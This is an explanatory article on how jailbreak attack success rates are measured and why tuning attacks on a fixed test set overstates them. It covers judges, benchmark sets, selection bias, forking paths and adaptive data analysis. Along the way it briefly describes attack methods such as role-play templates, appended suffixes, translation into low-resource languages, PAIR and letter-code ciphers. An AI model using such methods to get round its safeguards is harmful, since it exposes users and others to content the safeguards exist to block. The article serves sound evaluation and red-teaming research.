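# Jailbreak success rates when attacks are tuned on a fixed test set: what adaptive data analysis implies

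## What does a jailbreak success rate measure?

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help writing a phishing email. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a method for producing prompts, that gets a model to comply anyway. Researchers test jailbreaks on lists of harmful requests and report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of requests on which the attack worked. Inventors of new attacks use the ASR to show that their method is strong, and developers use it to show how well a model or defence resists attacks.

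Suppose a team writes 36 versions of one attack, runs each on the same 100 harmful requests, and gets success rates between 39% and 61%. It publishes the best version with its 61% score. That version did succeed on 61 of the 100 requests, but most readers take the figure as a forecast of how often the attack would work on other harmful requests. The team picked this version because it did best on these 100. Whether 61% is a fair forecast depends on what the number estimates and how the team arrived at the attack.

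### How one number comes about

Each item in the test set is a harmful request, something the model should refuse to help with. Researchers also call it a behaviour, a goal or a base prompt. The target model is the model under attack, together with its filters and settings. The attack turns each request into the prompt that the target model receives, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play template or adding a string of characters to the end. The judge then decides whether the response counts as a success. It may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another language model.

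*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) sets out a standard procedure in three steps. First, the attack produces one or more prompts for each request. Second, the target model answers every prompt, generating 512 tokens (word fragments) and always taking the most probable next token, so that the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Third, a classifier labels each answer 1 if the model did what the request asked or clearly tried to, and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these labels. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the answers could change the ASR by up to 30% under older judges that match strings of text.

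The judge matters even more, because judges differ in what they count as success. HarmBench's classifier looks for a real attempt, so a computer program with bugs can count. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge that grades how useful a response would be to an attacker. A refusal scores zero, and any other response scores the average of how specific and how convincing it is. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tested them on three models. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases put the ASR at 96.0%, while a language model that followed the StrongREJECT scoring instructions put it at 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses merely translated the request back into English.

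An ASR also includes requests that the model would have answered without any attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of the same requests under attack. The rate without an attack was therefore more than half the rate with one.

### The test sets in common use

Many of the requests in this literature come from four public sets, which researchers still rely on. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026), for example, tests an attack on AI agents with JailbreakBench and HarmBench. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, the oldest of the four. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced JailbreakBench in a 2024 paper of the same name. The table adds the newer MLCommons set.

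| Test set | Harmful requests | Requests reserved for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 500 in the original description; 520 by the count of Souly and colleagues | No official split |
| HarmBench | 510 (400 text only, 110 with images) | 100 for validation, 410 for testing |
| JailbreakBench | 100, plus 100 harmless counterparts | No official split |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | No official split |
| MLCommons v1.0 | 264 (24 in each of 11 hazard categories) | About 15 further requests |

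HarmBench is the only one of the four older sets with an official split. Its rules forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the test requests, or on requests that mean the same thing. AdvBench has no official split, but its creators made one for their own experiment. They tuned one attack string on 25 requests, tested it on 100 others, and reported the two rates separately. Later users of AdvBench have to make their own split or work without one.

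The test sets also overlap. Chao and colleagues took 18% of JailbreakBench's requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. A team that tunes an attack on AdvBench and reports results on JailbreakBench may already have tuned on up to 18 of the benchmark's 100 requests. About 10% of StrongREJECT also comes from AdvBench.

### The true success rate

The team with 36 versions knows its reported rate exactly, but it doesn't know the true success rate, which is the rate the same attack would have on the whole population of requests that its claim is about. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the difference with a medical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, that is a fact about those patients. Calling the treatment better than the old one is a claim about future patients,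 and the 65% is only evidence for it.

For a true success rate to exist at all, someone has to say what it is a rate of. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for three things: a probability distribution over harmful requests, a criterion that defines success, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and access to the model. Write R for a request drawn from the distribution, A(R) for the prompt that the attack makes from it, and M(A(R)) for the target model's response. Then

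true success rate = P[ M(A(R)) meets the success criterion for R ]

and, for a test on n requests with one response each,

reported ASR = (number of responses the judge accepts) / n.

The second line replaces the distribution with a finite list and the criterion with a judge that will make some mistakes. Either substitution can make the measured rate inaccurate, even if nobody tunes anything.

The list of requests is the weaker of the two in one respect, since none of the standard sets is a random sample from a well-defined population. Mazeika and colleagues wrote many of their requests by hand, guided by the usage policies of four AI companies. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 models, kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two models, and ranked them by how many models responded safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 per category from the top 75, preferring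 short, direct requests that are easy to transform. This is a sensible way to find requests that models often handle safely without an attack, so that an attack can raise the success rate. But a success rate on this set describes only requests of that kind, and Maple and colleagues note that the set is not a random sample of each hazard.

Some test sets contain requests that are hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten "political activities" requests in one set of 160 and found only one where compliance would clearly have broken the OpenAI policy the set was meant to reflect.

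### One attempt or many

The conditions must also say how many attempts the attacker gets. The formulas above allow one response per request, which gives a one-attempt rate. Many researchers instead give the attack up to K attempts on each request and count the request as broken if at least one succeeds:

any-of-K rate = (number of requests with at least one success in K attempts) / n.

The two can differ enormously. Suppose that each attempt on a given request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

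1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which each attempt has a p = 0.01 chance of success and the attacker makes K = 90 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. They add that the formula may not hold for attacks that are adjusted after each failure, because the attempts are then no longer independent.

Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how p varies between requests. For example, one model might have p = 0.01 for every request, while another has p = 1 for one request in a hundred and p = 0 for the rest. Both have a one-attempt rate of 1%, but with 90 attempts the first model's rate rises to about 60%, while the second's stays at 1%.

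Real models can behave much like the first one. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B with no attack, and the judge with the StrongREJECT instructions found no successes. When they sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request, the same judge found successes for half of the requests. A researcher can also make the test harder by requiring a prompt to succeed repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) treats the ASR as a function of the number of repeated evaluations, and notes that it can drop sharply between one and ten repeats because some prompts succeeded the first time by luck. All of these rates are legitimate, but readers can learn little about which attack is better by comparing a one-attempt rate for one with a 392-attempt rate for another, as Chouldechova and colleagues found in a published paper.

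### Sampling error, and the assumption behind it

Even with a perfect judge and a random sample of requests, the reported rate would differ from the true one by chance. Suppose an evaluator settles on an attack and only then draws n requests at random. Each request contributes a success with probability α, the true success rate. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the reported rate is right on average, with a standard error of

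√( α(1 − α) / n ).

For α = 0.5 and n = 100 this is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so about 95% of such tests would be within 10 points of the true rate. The error is about 7 points for 50 requests and 2.5 points for the 410 test requests in HarmBench. Near-duplicate requests make the error larger than the formula gives, because they carry less information than the same number of distinct requests. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in AdvBench.

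Some researchers do report this error. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that accept images, gives an ASR of 85.0% on 100 test cases, with a 95% interval from 76.7% to 90.7%. The closest competing attack scored 84.0%, and the researchers rightly advise caution about the one-point gap.

All of this assumes that the evaluator chose the attack independently of the test requests. The 95% interval around the example team's 61%, about 51% to 70%, would be sound if the team had picked that version beforehand or at random. But the team picked it for its score on these requests, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high (selection bias). The interval's formula doesn't account for the other 35 versions. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore list the best attack's success rate on new requests separately from its success rate on the requests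 used to build and select it, though researchers publish both as ASR.

Independence can fail wherever a result on the test requests influences a later decision. An evaluator has at least six opportunities for this:

- The template. The team tries several wordings and keeps the one with the highest score.
- The attacker's instructions. In some attacks a second language model writes the prompts, and the evaluator rewrites its instructions after seeing which requests it failed on.
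- The hyperparameters, such as the number of attempts or of parallel searches. These can matter a great deal. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites requests led a science-fiction template by 32 points. It trailed by 50 after they changed both the number of responses allowed and the number of searches.
- The stopping rule. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, success against models outside the search rose at first and then fell as the search went on. An evaluator who locates the peak by checking the test requests has tuned on them.
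- Dropped requests. The evaluator removes a request as unclear or impossible after the attack has failed on it. Maple and colleagues replaced attack prompts that had come out invalid or incomplete, which is a milder case, since their stated reason concerned the prompt and not the model's response.
- The choice of judge. With a gap like the one between 96.0% and 2.7%, an evaluator who looks at the scores before choosing a judge can choose the result.

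Every attack developer has to make most of these decisions, and it is fine to make them by trial and error on requests outside the test set. Some attacks search for a new prompt on each request. In those cases the search is part of the attack, so only the design of the search has to be independent of the test requests.

Maple and colleagues came close to this standard. They chose each attack's configuration by its success rate on roughly 15 development requests, and kept those requests out of the results. They also meant to exclude any model used in the tuning, since tuning can fit an attack to a particular model as well as to a list of requests. But they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo both to compare configurations and as one of the eight models in the results, and they warn that their estimate of how much safety it loses under attack may be too high.

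## Why does picking the best attack on one test set overstate it?

The team with 36 versions of its attack saw success rates from 39% to 61%. Suppose every version would succeed on half of all harmful requests. On a test of 100 requests, each score would have a standard error of 5 points, and luck alone would put the highest of 36 scores at about 61% on average and the lowest at about 39%. The team's results are therefore what one would expect if the rewording had made no difference. In that case, the winning version would succeed on about 50% of new requests, and the published figure would be 11 points too high.

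Picking the version with the highest score introduces bias, even though each score in this example is unbiased on its own. A version can come first because it is good or because these 100 requests happened to suit it, and you can't tell which from the score.

### The size of the bias

Assume that the team writes k variants before it sees any results and tests them all on the same n requests. Variant j has a true success rate α_j and a score S_j. The team reports the score of the winner, w. The selection bias is the average difference between the winner's score and the winner's own true success rate:

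selection bias = E[ S_w − α_w ].

If every variant has the same true rate α, this is the average highest score minus α. With 100 requests the scores are close to normally distributed, with standard error σ = √( α(1 − α) / n ). For independent scores, then,

selection bias = σ · m_k,

where m_k is the average value of the largest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the results for α = 50% and n = 100, along with an upper bound explained below.

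| Variants (k) | m_k | Average best score | Selection bias | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7% | 7.7 points | 10.7 points |
| 36 | 2.12 | 60.6% | 10.6 points | 13.4 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5% | 12.5 points | 15.2 points |

The first few variants add most of the bias. Going from 1 to 10 variants adds almost 8 points, and going from 10 to 100 adds 5 more. Testing on more requests reduces the bias slowly, since the team needs four times as many to halve it. On the 410 test requests in HarmBench, picking the best of 36 equally good variants would still produce a bias of about 5 points.

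The upper bound doesn't need the normal approximation, equal variants or independent scores. It needs only requests drawn independently and a list of variants fixed in advance. The winner's error, S_w − α_w, can't be larger than the largest error among the k variants, so it is enough to bound the average of that largest error. Each score is an average of n values between 0 and 1, and for such averages a standard result (Hoeffding's lemma) gives, for any λ > 0,

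E[ exp( λ(S_j − α_j) ) ] ≤ exp( λ² / 8n ).

The exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of all k errors. Together with Jensen's inequality, this gives

exp( λ · E[largest error] ) ≤ k · exp( λ² / 8n ).

Taking logarithms and dividing by λ leaves E[largest error] ≤ ln k / λ + λ / 8n. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √( 8n ln k ), where it gives

selection bias ≤ √( ln k / 2n ).

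If a team writes version 12 of an attack after seeing how versions 1 to 11 scored, it can't use this formula with k = 12, because different scores would have led it to write a different version 12. This adaptive search needs its own bounds.

### Variants share their luck

Variants tested on the same requests don't have independent errors. If the test set happens to contain more easy requests than the population does, every variant scores too high. That shared luck can't decide which variant wins, so it adds nothing to the selection bias. Suppose that any two scores have correlation ρ. Splitting each error into a shared part and a part specific to the variant gives

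selection bias = σ · √(1 − ρ) · m_k.

For 36 variants on 100 requests, the bias falls from 10.6 points to 7.5 at ρ = 0.5 and to 3.3 at ρ = 0.9. The shared error remains, but it is as likely to lower the result as to raise it, and the ordinary confidence interval accounts for it.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that image classifiers built for the ImageNet benchmark agreed in their predictions far more often than their accuracy would imply. They also proved that such agreement limits overfitting to a reused test set.

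Different versions of a jailbreak may succeed on quite different requests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt based on the target model's responses. They ran it with three instruction templates on 100 HarmBench requests. After one round against Mistral-7B, the templates had success rates of 24%, 19% and 17%. At least one template succeeded on 48% of the requests, close to the 49% expected if the templates had succeeded independently of each other. After three rounds, the figure was 88%, compared with 93% under independence. Success with one of these templates was a poor predictor of success with another, so for variants like these, correlation would only slightly reduce the overstatement from picking the best. Minor rewordings of a single template are probably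 much more alike.

### Real differences shrink it

The overstatement is largest when the variants are equally good. When one variant is much better than the others, it scores highest on almost any test set, so luck has little effect on which variant is picked.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied the same effect in decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value. In a simulation with three equal options, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. The bias falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard error apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. The original figures understated the bias (0.22 instead of 0.54, for example), and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction. For success rates near 50% on 100 requests, the standard error is 5 points, so gaps of 15 points between variants would cut the bias from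 about 4 points to less than half a point.

With only two variants, a short formula covers both the gap and the correlation. Let d be the gap between their true success rates, s the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, and φ the standard normal density. Then

selection bias = s · φ(d / s).

When the higher-scoring of two attacks is picked, its score overstates its true success rate on average. Let s be the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores. If the noise is roughly normal, the overstatement is largest, at 0.40s, when the attacks are equally good, and falls to 0.05s when their true success rates differ by 2s. Positive correlation between the scores makes s smaller.

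Leaderboards of language models show the combined effect of the two limits. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top score was overstated on 14 benchmarks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, had 173 entries tested on 500 programming tasks, with a top score of 79.2%. If all 173 entries had been equally good and independent, the formula σ · m_k would give a bias of almost 5 points. Xu and colleagues estimated 0.9 points, because most entries were too weak to compete for first place. The largest bias, 3.9 points, came from a test with 50 tasks on which 19 models were too close to separate. In a separate check, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winner again on the other half, where its score was 2.4 points lower on average.

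Even a one-point bias can matter for claims of a new record. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Jailbreak papers sometimes report leads of that size on test sets with a fifth as many items as SWE-bench Verified.

Tuned prompts are more like attack templates than whole models are, and they give similar figures. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to report the best prompt from a shortlist, using exam questions in mathematics and law. Picking the best prompt and scoring it on the same questions gave results 0.7 to 0.9 points higher, on average, than picking it on half the questions and scoring it on the rest. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference in prompt quality, because choosing on half the questions will sometimes select a worse prompt.

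The test sets were larger and the candidates fewer than in the example with 36 versions. The error can be much greater when the sets are small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) covers systems that repeatedly generate new candidates and keep the best. After 19 generations, the measured gains were too high by 10.8 points with 16 test items, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256. These loops are adaptive, so the formulas above don't apply to them directly.

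### A published grid of 36 settings

The best public data on this question for jailbreaks come from the paper by Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, who also tested an attack called bijection learning. The attacker teaches the target model a letter code through examples in the prompt, then sends the harmful request in that code. The researchers tried six values each for how many letters the code leaves unchanged and how many teaching examples the prompt includes, and ran all 36 settings on the same 100 HarmBench requests. The success rates on Mistral-7B were as follows.

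| Letters left unchanged | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 6 examples | 8 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | 15% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 18 | 23% | 12% | 12% | 15% | 13% | 12% |
| 26 | 81% | 80% | 51% | 70% | 63% | 49% |

The best setting scored 81%, 65 points above the mean of 15.9%. Almost all of this gap comes from real differences between the settings rather than luck. If all 36 settings had a true success rate of 16%, each score would have a standard error of under 4 points, and the best score would be about 24% on average.

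The selection bias depends on which settings could have won on a different sample of requests. The runner-up scored 80%, so it could easily have come first. The next best scored 70% and would have needed much more luck. That leaves the winner and runner-up, each with a standard error of about 4 points. If they are equally good and their errors are independent, the formula for two variants gives a bias of 0.40 × 5.6, or about 2 points. The bias would be smaller if the two settings tend to fail on the same requests. The best guess for the winner's true success rate is therefore around 79%, subject to the usual sampling error.

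*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) gives a more general reason: the bias depends on how much information the choice of winner carries about the noise in the scores. In the notation used here, the bound becomes √( I / 2n ), where I is the mutual information between the scores and the identity of the winner. Setting I to its maximum, ln k, gives the earlier bound. I is close to zero when the same setting would win on nearly any test set.

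On other models, the settings' scores can be closer together. On Qwen3-0.6B, the six settings in the bottom row scored 33%, 37%, 37%, 39%, 39% and 52%. If these six were equally good, the highest score would overstate that setting's true rate by about 6 points on average. The 52% setting may really be better than the rest, but 100 requests are too few to be sure.

The 81% has a larger problem than selection bias. The six best settings leave all 26 letters of the alphabet unchanged, so they don't disguise the request. Mistral-7B may have been willing to answer many of these requests when they were written in plain English. Testing the model without the attack would reveal this, but testing the attack on new requests would not.

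### What the Variant Sensitivity Measure measures

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal use the grid to argue that papers should report more than the best setting. They propose a Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM):

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

For the grid, this is (81 − 15.9) / 81 = 0.80. A value near 0 means all settings work about equally well, and a value near 1 means only a few work. The paper describes the 81% as overstating typical performance by a factor of five, which is true if "typical" means the average over these 36 settings. This doesn't imply that the winning setting will do worse on new requests.

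The VSM can be low when selection bias is high. If 36 variants all had a true success rate of 50%, the best would score 60.6% on average. The VSM would be only 0.17, yet the 10.6-point gap would be entirely luck. The grid's VSM is almost five times as high, but its selection bias is only about a fifth as large. Testing the grid on a million requests would remove the selection bias and leave the VSM near 0.80. The VSM also depends on which failures the researchers include. Adding 36 settings that never work would raise it to 0.90 without changing the winner's score or its bias.

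The VSM is still useful for judging how carefully an attacker must choose the settings, even if an attacker will just use the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal accept that the best ASR is a legitimate figure, but they point out that it misses requests on which only other settings succeed. They therefore add Union Coverage, the share of requests that at least one setting broke, which was 100% for the grid. This is an any-of-K rate with K = 36, and it describes an attacker who tries every setting on every request.

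Their paper also notes that researchers often compare a new attack with a single configuration of an older one. Selection bias can seriously distort this comparison. Suppose the two attacks are equally good, but the new attack's developers try 36 equally good versions of it and run the older attack once. On 100 requests, the best of the 36 scores will exceed the older attack's score by 10.6 points on average if the scores are independent.

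### The garden of forking paths

So far, the team has run every variant on a list. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the same problem arises even when researchers run only one analysis, if they would have run a different one had the data come out differently.

They distinguish four procedures, which have direct counterparts in the testing of jailbreaks:

- The researcher has a single possible test and runs it. An evaluator might receive a finished attack and score it once under fixed rules.
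- The researcher picks one test from many before seeing the data. An evaluator might commit in writing to a template, a judge and a list of requests.
- The researcher runs one test but settles its details after seeing the data. An evaluator might run one template, read the responses and then decide which of them count as successes.
- The researcher runs many tests and reports the best, like the team with 36 versions.

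Gelman and Loken believe that many researchers settle the details of their analysis after seeing the data, while sincerely thinking they chose the test beforehand. In one of their examples, a psychology paper by Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink shirts. Beall and Tracy insisted that they had planned to test only this hypothesis, but a result for red alone or pink alone would also have fitted their theory. They also counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile, while a similar paper in the same journal compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Each choice seems natural once the data are in. But a p-value measures how often a procedure would produce such a result by chance, and that procedure includes the choices the researchers would have made if the data had been different.

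The same reasoning applies to an ASR. Suppose a team tests a template with a true success rate of 50% on 100 requests. If the score is 50% or more, the team publishes it. Otherwise, the team writes a second, equally good template and publishes that score, whatever it is. About half the time, the team stops after the first template and can truthfully say it tried only one. The scores it publishes in those cases still average about 54%, because it would have replaced any score below 50%. Over all cases, the average is about 52% if the two scores are independent.

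Deliberate searching is the more familiar problem. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data. They simulated experiments in which no effect existed, using a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time. On its own, choosing between two outcome measures or their average raised that rate to 9.5%, adding participants after a disappointing result raised it to 7.7%, the option of controlling for gender to 11.7%, and the option of dropping one of three conditions to 12.6%. Using all four together raised it to 60.7%. They also ran a real experiment on 20 students and reached the false conclusion that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger.

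Simmons and colleagues wrote that such exploration "is not the by-product of malicious intent" and blamed ambiguous decisions combined with the wish for a significant result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, themselves included, had readily admitted to dropping measures or participants, and had thought it wrong only "the way it is wrong to jaywalk". Gelman and Loken came to regret words like "fishing" and "p-hacking" because researchers who know they never searched for significance may conclude that the problem doesn't concern them.

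Most of the decisions in these psychology papers have a close equivalent in red-team evaluations, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

| Decision | In psychology | In a red-team evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the outcome | Counting red shirts, pink shirts or both | Counting vague or partial compliance as success, or not |
| Which cases to leave out | Excluding participants who gave uncertain dates | Dropping requests as "unclear" after the attack fails on them |
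| Which groups to report | Reporting an effect in everyone, or only in men | Reporting all hazard categories, or only those where the attack works |
| When to stop | Adding participants if the result is not significant | Adding requests or search steps if the score disappoints |
| Which conditions to keep | Dropping one of three conditions | Leaving out a template or a target model |
| What to adjust for | Controlling for gender, or not | Subtracting successes that occur without an attack, or not |

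Several of these choices concern preparing the data rather than analyzing it. *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) treats both kinds alike, because either can depend on what the researcher has seen.

The analogy is limited because some decisions change what the score means, rather than just selecting among noisy scores. Choosing between two judges on 50 requests can add at most √( ln 2 / 100 ), or about 8 points, of selection bias relative to the rate the chosen judge would give on the whole population. But when Nguyen and colleagues sampled repeated answers to unchanged requests, a check for refusal phrases put the success rate at 100%, twice the rate from the judge with the StrongREJECT instructions. Most of that gap comes from different definitions of success, so new requests would not remove it.

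The limit on response length may have the same effect, since HarmBench found that longer responses lowered the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that extra text at the end can make a harmful answer harmless, and suspect that the judges' error rates vary with length. A team that sets the limit after looking at its scores may only be choosing a length at which judge errors raise its ASR.

When a developer picks the best attack on a test set, its score still describes what happened on that test, but the usual confidence interval no longer holds for other requests. Gelman and Loken make a similar point about p-values in their own field. They have some sympathy with researchers who say they are just reporting what they found, but point out that those researchers give up the p-value. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to their decisions in advance, would prevent the problem, but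 Gelman and Loken say it would hardly have been possible in most of their own projects, where they learned a great deal by looking at the data.

They also say that forking paths matter little when real differences are large, samples are large and measurements are precise. The grid meets the first condition, since no plausible choice among its settings could turn a true rate of 16% into a score of 81% by luck. A one-point lead over a rival attack on 100 requests meets none of the three conditions. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, equates forking paths with the adaptivity that arises when machine learning competitors adjust their models after each test score.

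### How often researchers leave out the correction

Statistical methods can correct for the overstated result of a selected winner, but researchers in at least one field rarely use them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) surveyed papers published in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimate a model from data, use it to find a better decision policy (for example, on prices or hospital care), and report the improvement. A keyword search found 875 papers. A language model narrowed these to 111 based on their titles and abstracts, and the researchers read those in full and kept 55.

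In 53 of the 55 papers, the researchers judged the new policy with the same kind of model that had selected it, and in 35 of those they used the very same model. Any error that made a policy look too good could therefore help it get selected and then inflate its reported benefit. Only five of the 53 papers included any correction for this. Nine gave confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for the selection. More often, in 25 papers, the researchers defended their results by arguing that the model predicted accurately.

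Bastani and colleagues simulated a setting in which no policy for assigning refugees to cities could beat random assignment. Estimates from the usual method still showed employment gains of around 60%.

Such large errors don't carry over directly to jailbreaks, because the management researchers had to predict the results of decisions nobody took, and a biased prediction model can mislead them even on new data. A jailbreak evaluator can run every attack and observe the responses. Bastani and colleagues note that existing corrections work well when the choice is among a finite set of options with unbiased estimates. A team with 36 prewritten templates meets those conditions if its judge is accurate, so it has less excuse for publishing the best template's score uncorrected.

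## How much more can go wrong when each try depends on the last?

Jailbreak developers rarely write all their variants in advance, although the formulas for picking the best one assume they do. They usually run version 1, look at the result, change something and run version 2 on the same requests. This makes the testing adaptive, meaning that each step depends on earlier results from the same data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) began the general study of how wrong the results of such testing can be.

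When each attack depends on the scores of earlier ones, the measured success rate can be much more wrong than when the best attack is picked from a fixed list. In the worst case, 100 scores on a fixed set of 100 requests are enough to make an attack with a true success rate of 50% appear to succeed 79% of the time.

### An attack success rate is a statistical query

In a statistical query, an analyst picks a function q that gives each member x of a population a value between 0 and 1, and asks for its population average, E[q(x)]. Examples are the share of people over six feet tall and the accuracy of a classifier. Dwork and colleagues count an answer as valid if it is within a chosen tolerance τ of the population average.

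An attack fits this description if the population consists of harmful requests. For an attack A, let q_A(x) = 1 if the judge accepts the target model's response to A's prompt for request x, and 0 otherwise. Then

population average of q_A = true success rate of A, as measured by this judge

test-set average of q_A = reported ASR of A.

If the target model samples its responses at random, q_A(x) is the probability of success on x, and the sampling adds some noise to the reported ASR. An any-of-K rate is also a statistical query, with q_A(x) = 1 if at least one of the K attempts succeeds. The highest ASR among 36 templates is not a statistical query, because it isn't an average over requests. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) extended the theory to quantities like this one, requiring only that replacing one of the n requests changes the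 result by at most 1/n.

An adaptive evaluator asks k such queries and can use the earlier answers in any way to choose each new one. The theory makes no assumption about the evaluator's skill or motives.

### Why the union bound fails

For one attack chosen before the test, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P[ |ASR − true success rate| > τ ] ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²n).

For k attacks chosen before the test, the chance that at least one score is off by more than τ is at most the sum of the separate chances, which the union bound puts at no more than 2k exp(−2τ²n). With 100 requests and 36 attacks, all 36 scores are within 19 points of their true rates with at least 95% probability, compared with 14 points for a single attack. The error is of order √(ln k / n), so it grows slowly as k increases.

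Each term in that sum concerns one fixed attack and averages over all the test sets that chance could have produced. But if the team writes version 12 after seeing eleven scores, the attack they write depends on this test set, and perhaps on some accident in it. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover that case.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, repair the argument with a tree of possible analyses. The root is version 1 of the attack. Each score that version 1 could have received has a branch leading to the version 2 that the team would have written after that score. The tree continues like this up to version k. If the team's reactions depend on the test set only through the scores, the whole tree is fixed before anyone draws the requests. The union bound therefore applies, but it has to cover every attack in the tree.

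A score on 100 requests has 101 possible values, so after 35 scores there are 101^35 possible histories, each of which could lead to a different version 36. With that number in place of k, the margin of the 95% guarantee widens from 19 points to 91, which makes the guarantee practically worthless. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, similarly describes Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths as a hidden multiple-comparisons problem that can grow exponentially.

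In general, the tree gives an error bound of order √( k ln(n + 1) / n ), with k under the root rather than ln k. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Characterization of Overfitting in Robust Multiclass Classification*, count histories in this way for tests of robust accuracy, the share of items a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker can alter them slightly. For a fixed test-set size and population, they also construct searches that come within logarithmic factors of the resulting bound. A simple example with jailbreak templates shows how a search can get close to it.

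### How random choices can score 79%

Suppose that templates A and B each work on half of all harmful requests, and never on the same request. Exactly one of them therefore works on any given request. A rule assigns one of the two templates to every request, including requests outside the test set, and an evaluator creates k such rules by flipping coins. The coins carry no information about which template works, so every rule has a true success rate of 50%. The evaluator then does the following:

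1. Run each rule on the n test requests and look only at its score.
2. Reverse every rule that scored under 50%, by swapping A and B throughout. A rule that scored 46% becomes a rule that scores 54%, with no further testing.
3. Let the k rules vote on each request, and use the template with more votes. A coin flip settles ties.
4. Run this final attack on the same n requests and report its score.

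On new requests the final attack still succeeds half the time, because a majority vote among coin flips is another coin flip. On the test requests it does better. The score of a random rule has a standard error of 1/(2√n). A normally distributed variable is on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard errors from its mean, and step 2 puts all of that distance above 50%. The average score of a rule after step 2 is therefore

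1/2 + 0.80 / (2√n),

or 54% for 100 requests. Since the procedure treats all test requests alike, this is also the probability that a given rule now assigns the working template to a given test request.

Take one test request, and count a vote for the working template as +1 and a vote for the other as −1. Each vote has a mean of 0.80/√n and a variance close to 1. The votes are independent of each other because the rules are. The total of k votes therefore has a mean of 0.80k/√n and a standard deviation of about √k. The majority picks the working template with probability

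P[total > 0] ≈ Φ( 0.80 √(k/n) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For k = n = 100 this is Φ(0.80), or 79%. The table compares the vote with simply picking the best of the k original rules on 100 requests. The true success rate is 50% in every case.

| Rules tested (k) | Average score of the best rule | Average score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 60% |
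| 36 | 61% | 68% |
| 100 | 63% | 79% |
| 400 | 65% | 94% |

When k is much smaller than n, the vote overstates the true rate by about 0.32√(k/n). To keep the error constant, the test set must grow in proportion to the number of scores, but only with its logarithm for a fixed list. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives the same two rates, √(log k / n) for a fixed list and √(k/n) for the vote, and illustrates the second with a vote that drops the weak rules instead of reversing them. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an analyst fits a linear model with d attributes to pure noise. The apparent pattern has strength √(2/π) · √(d/n), with the same constant of 0.80.

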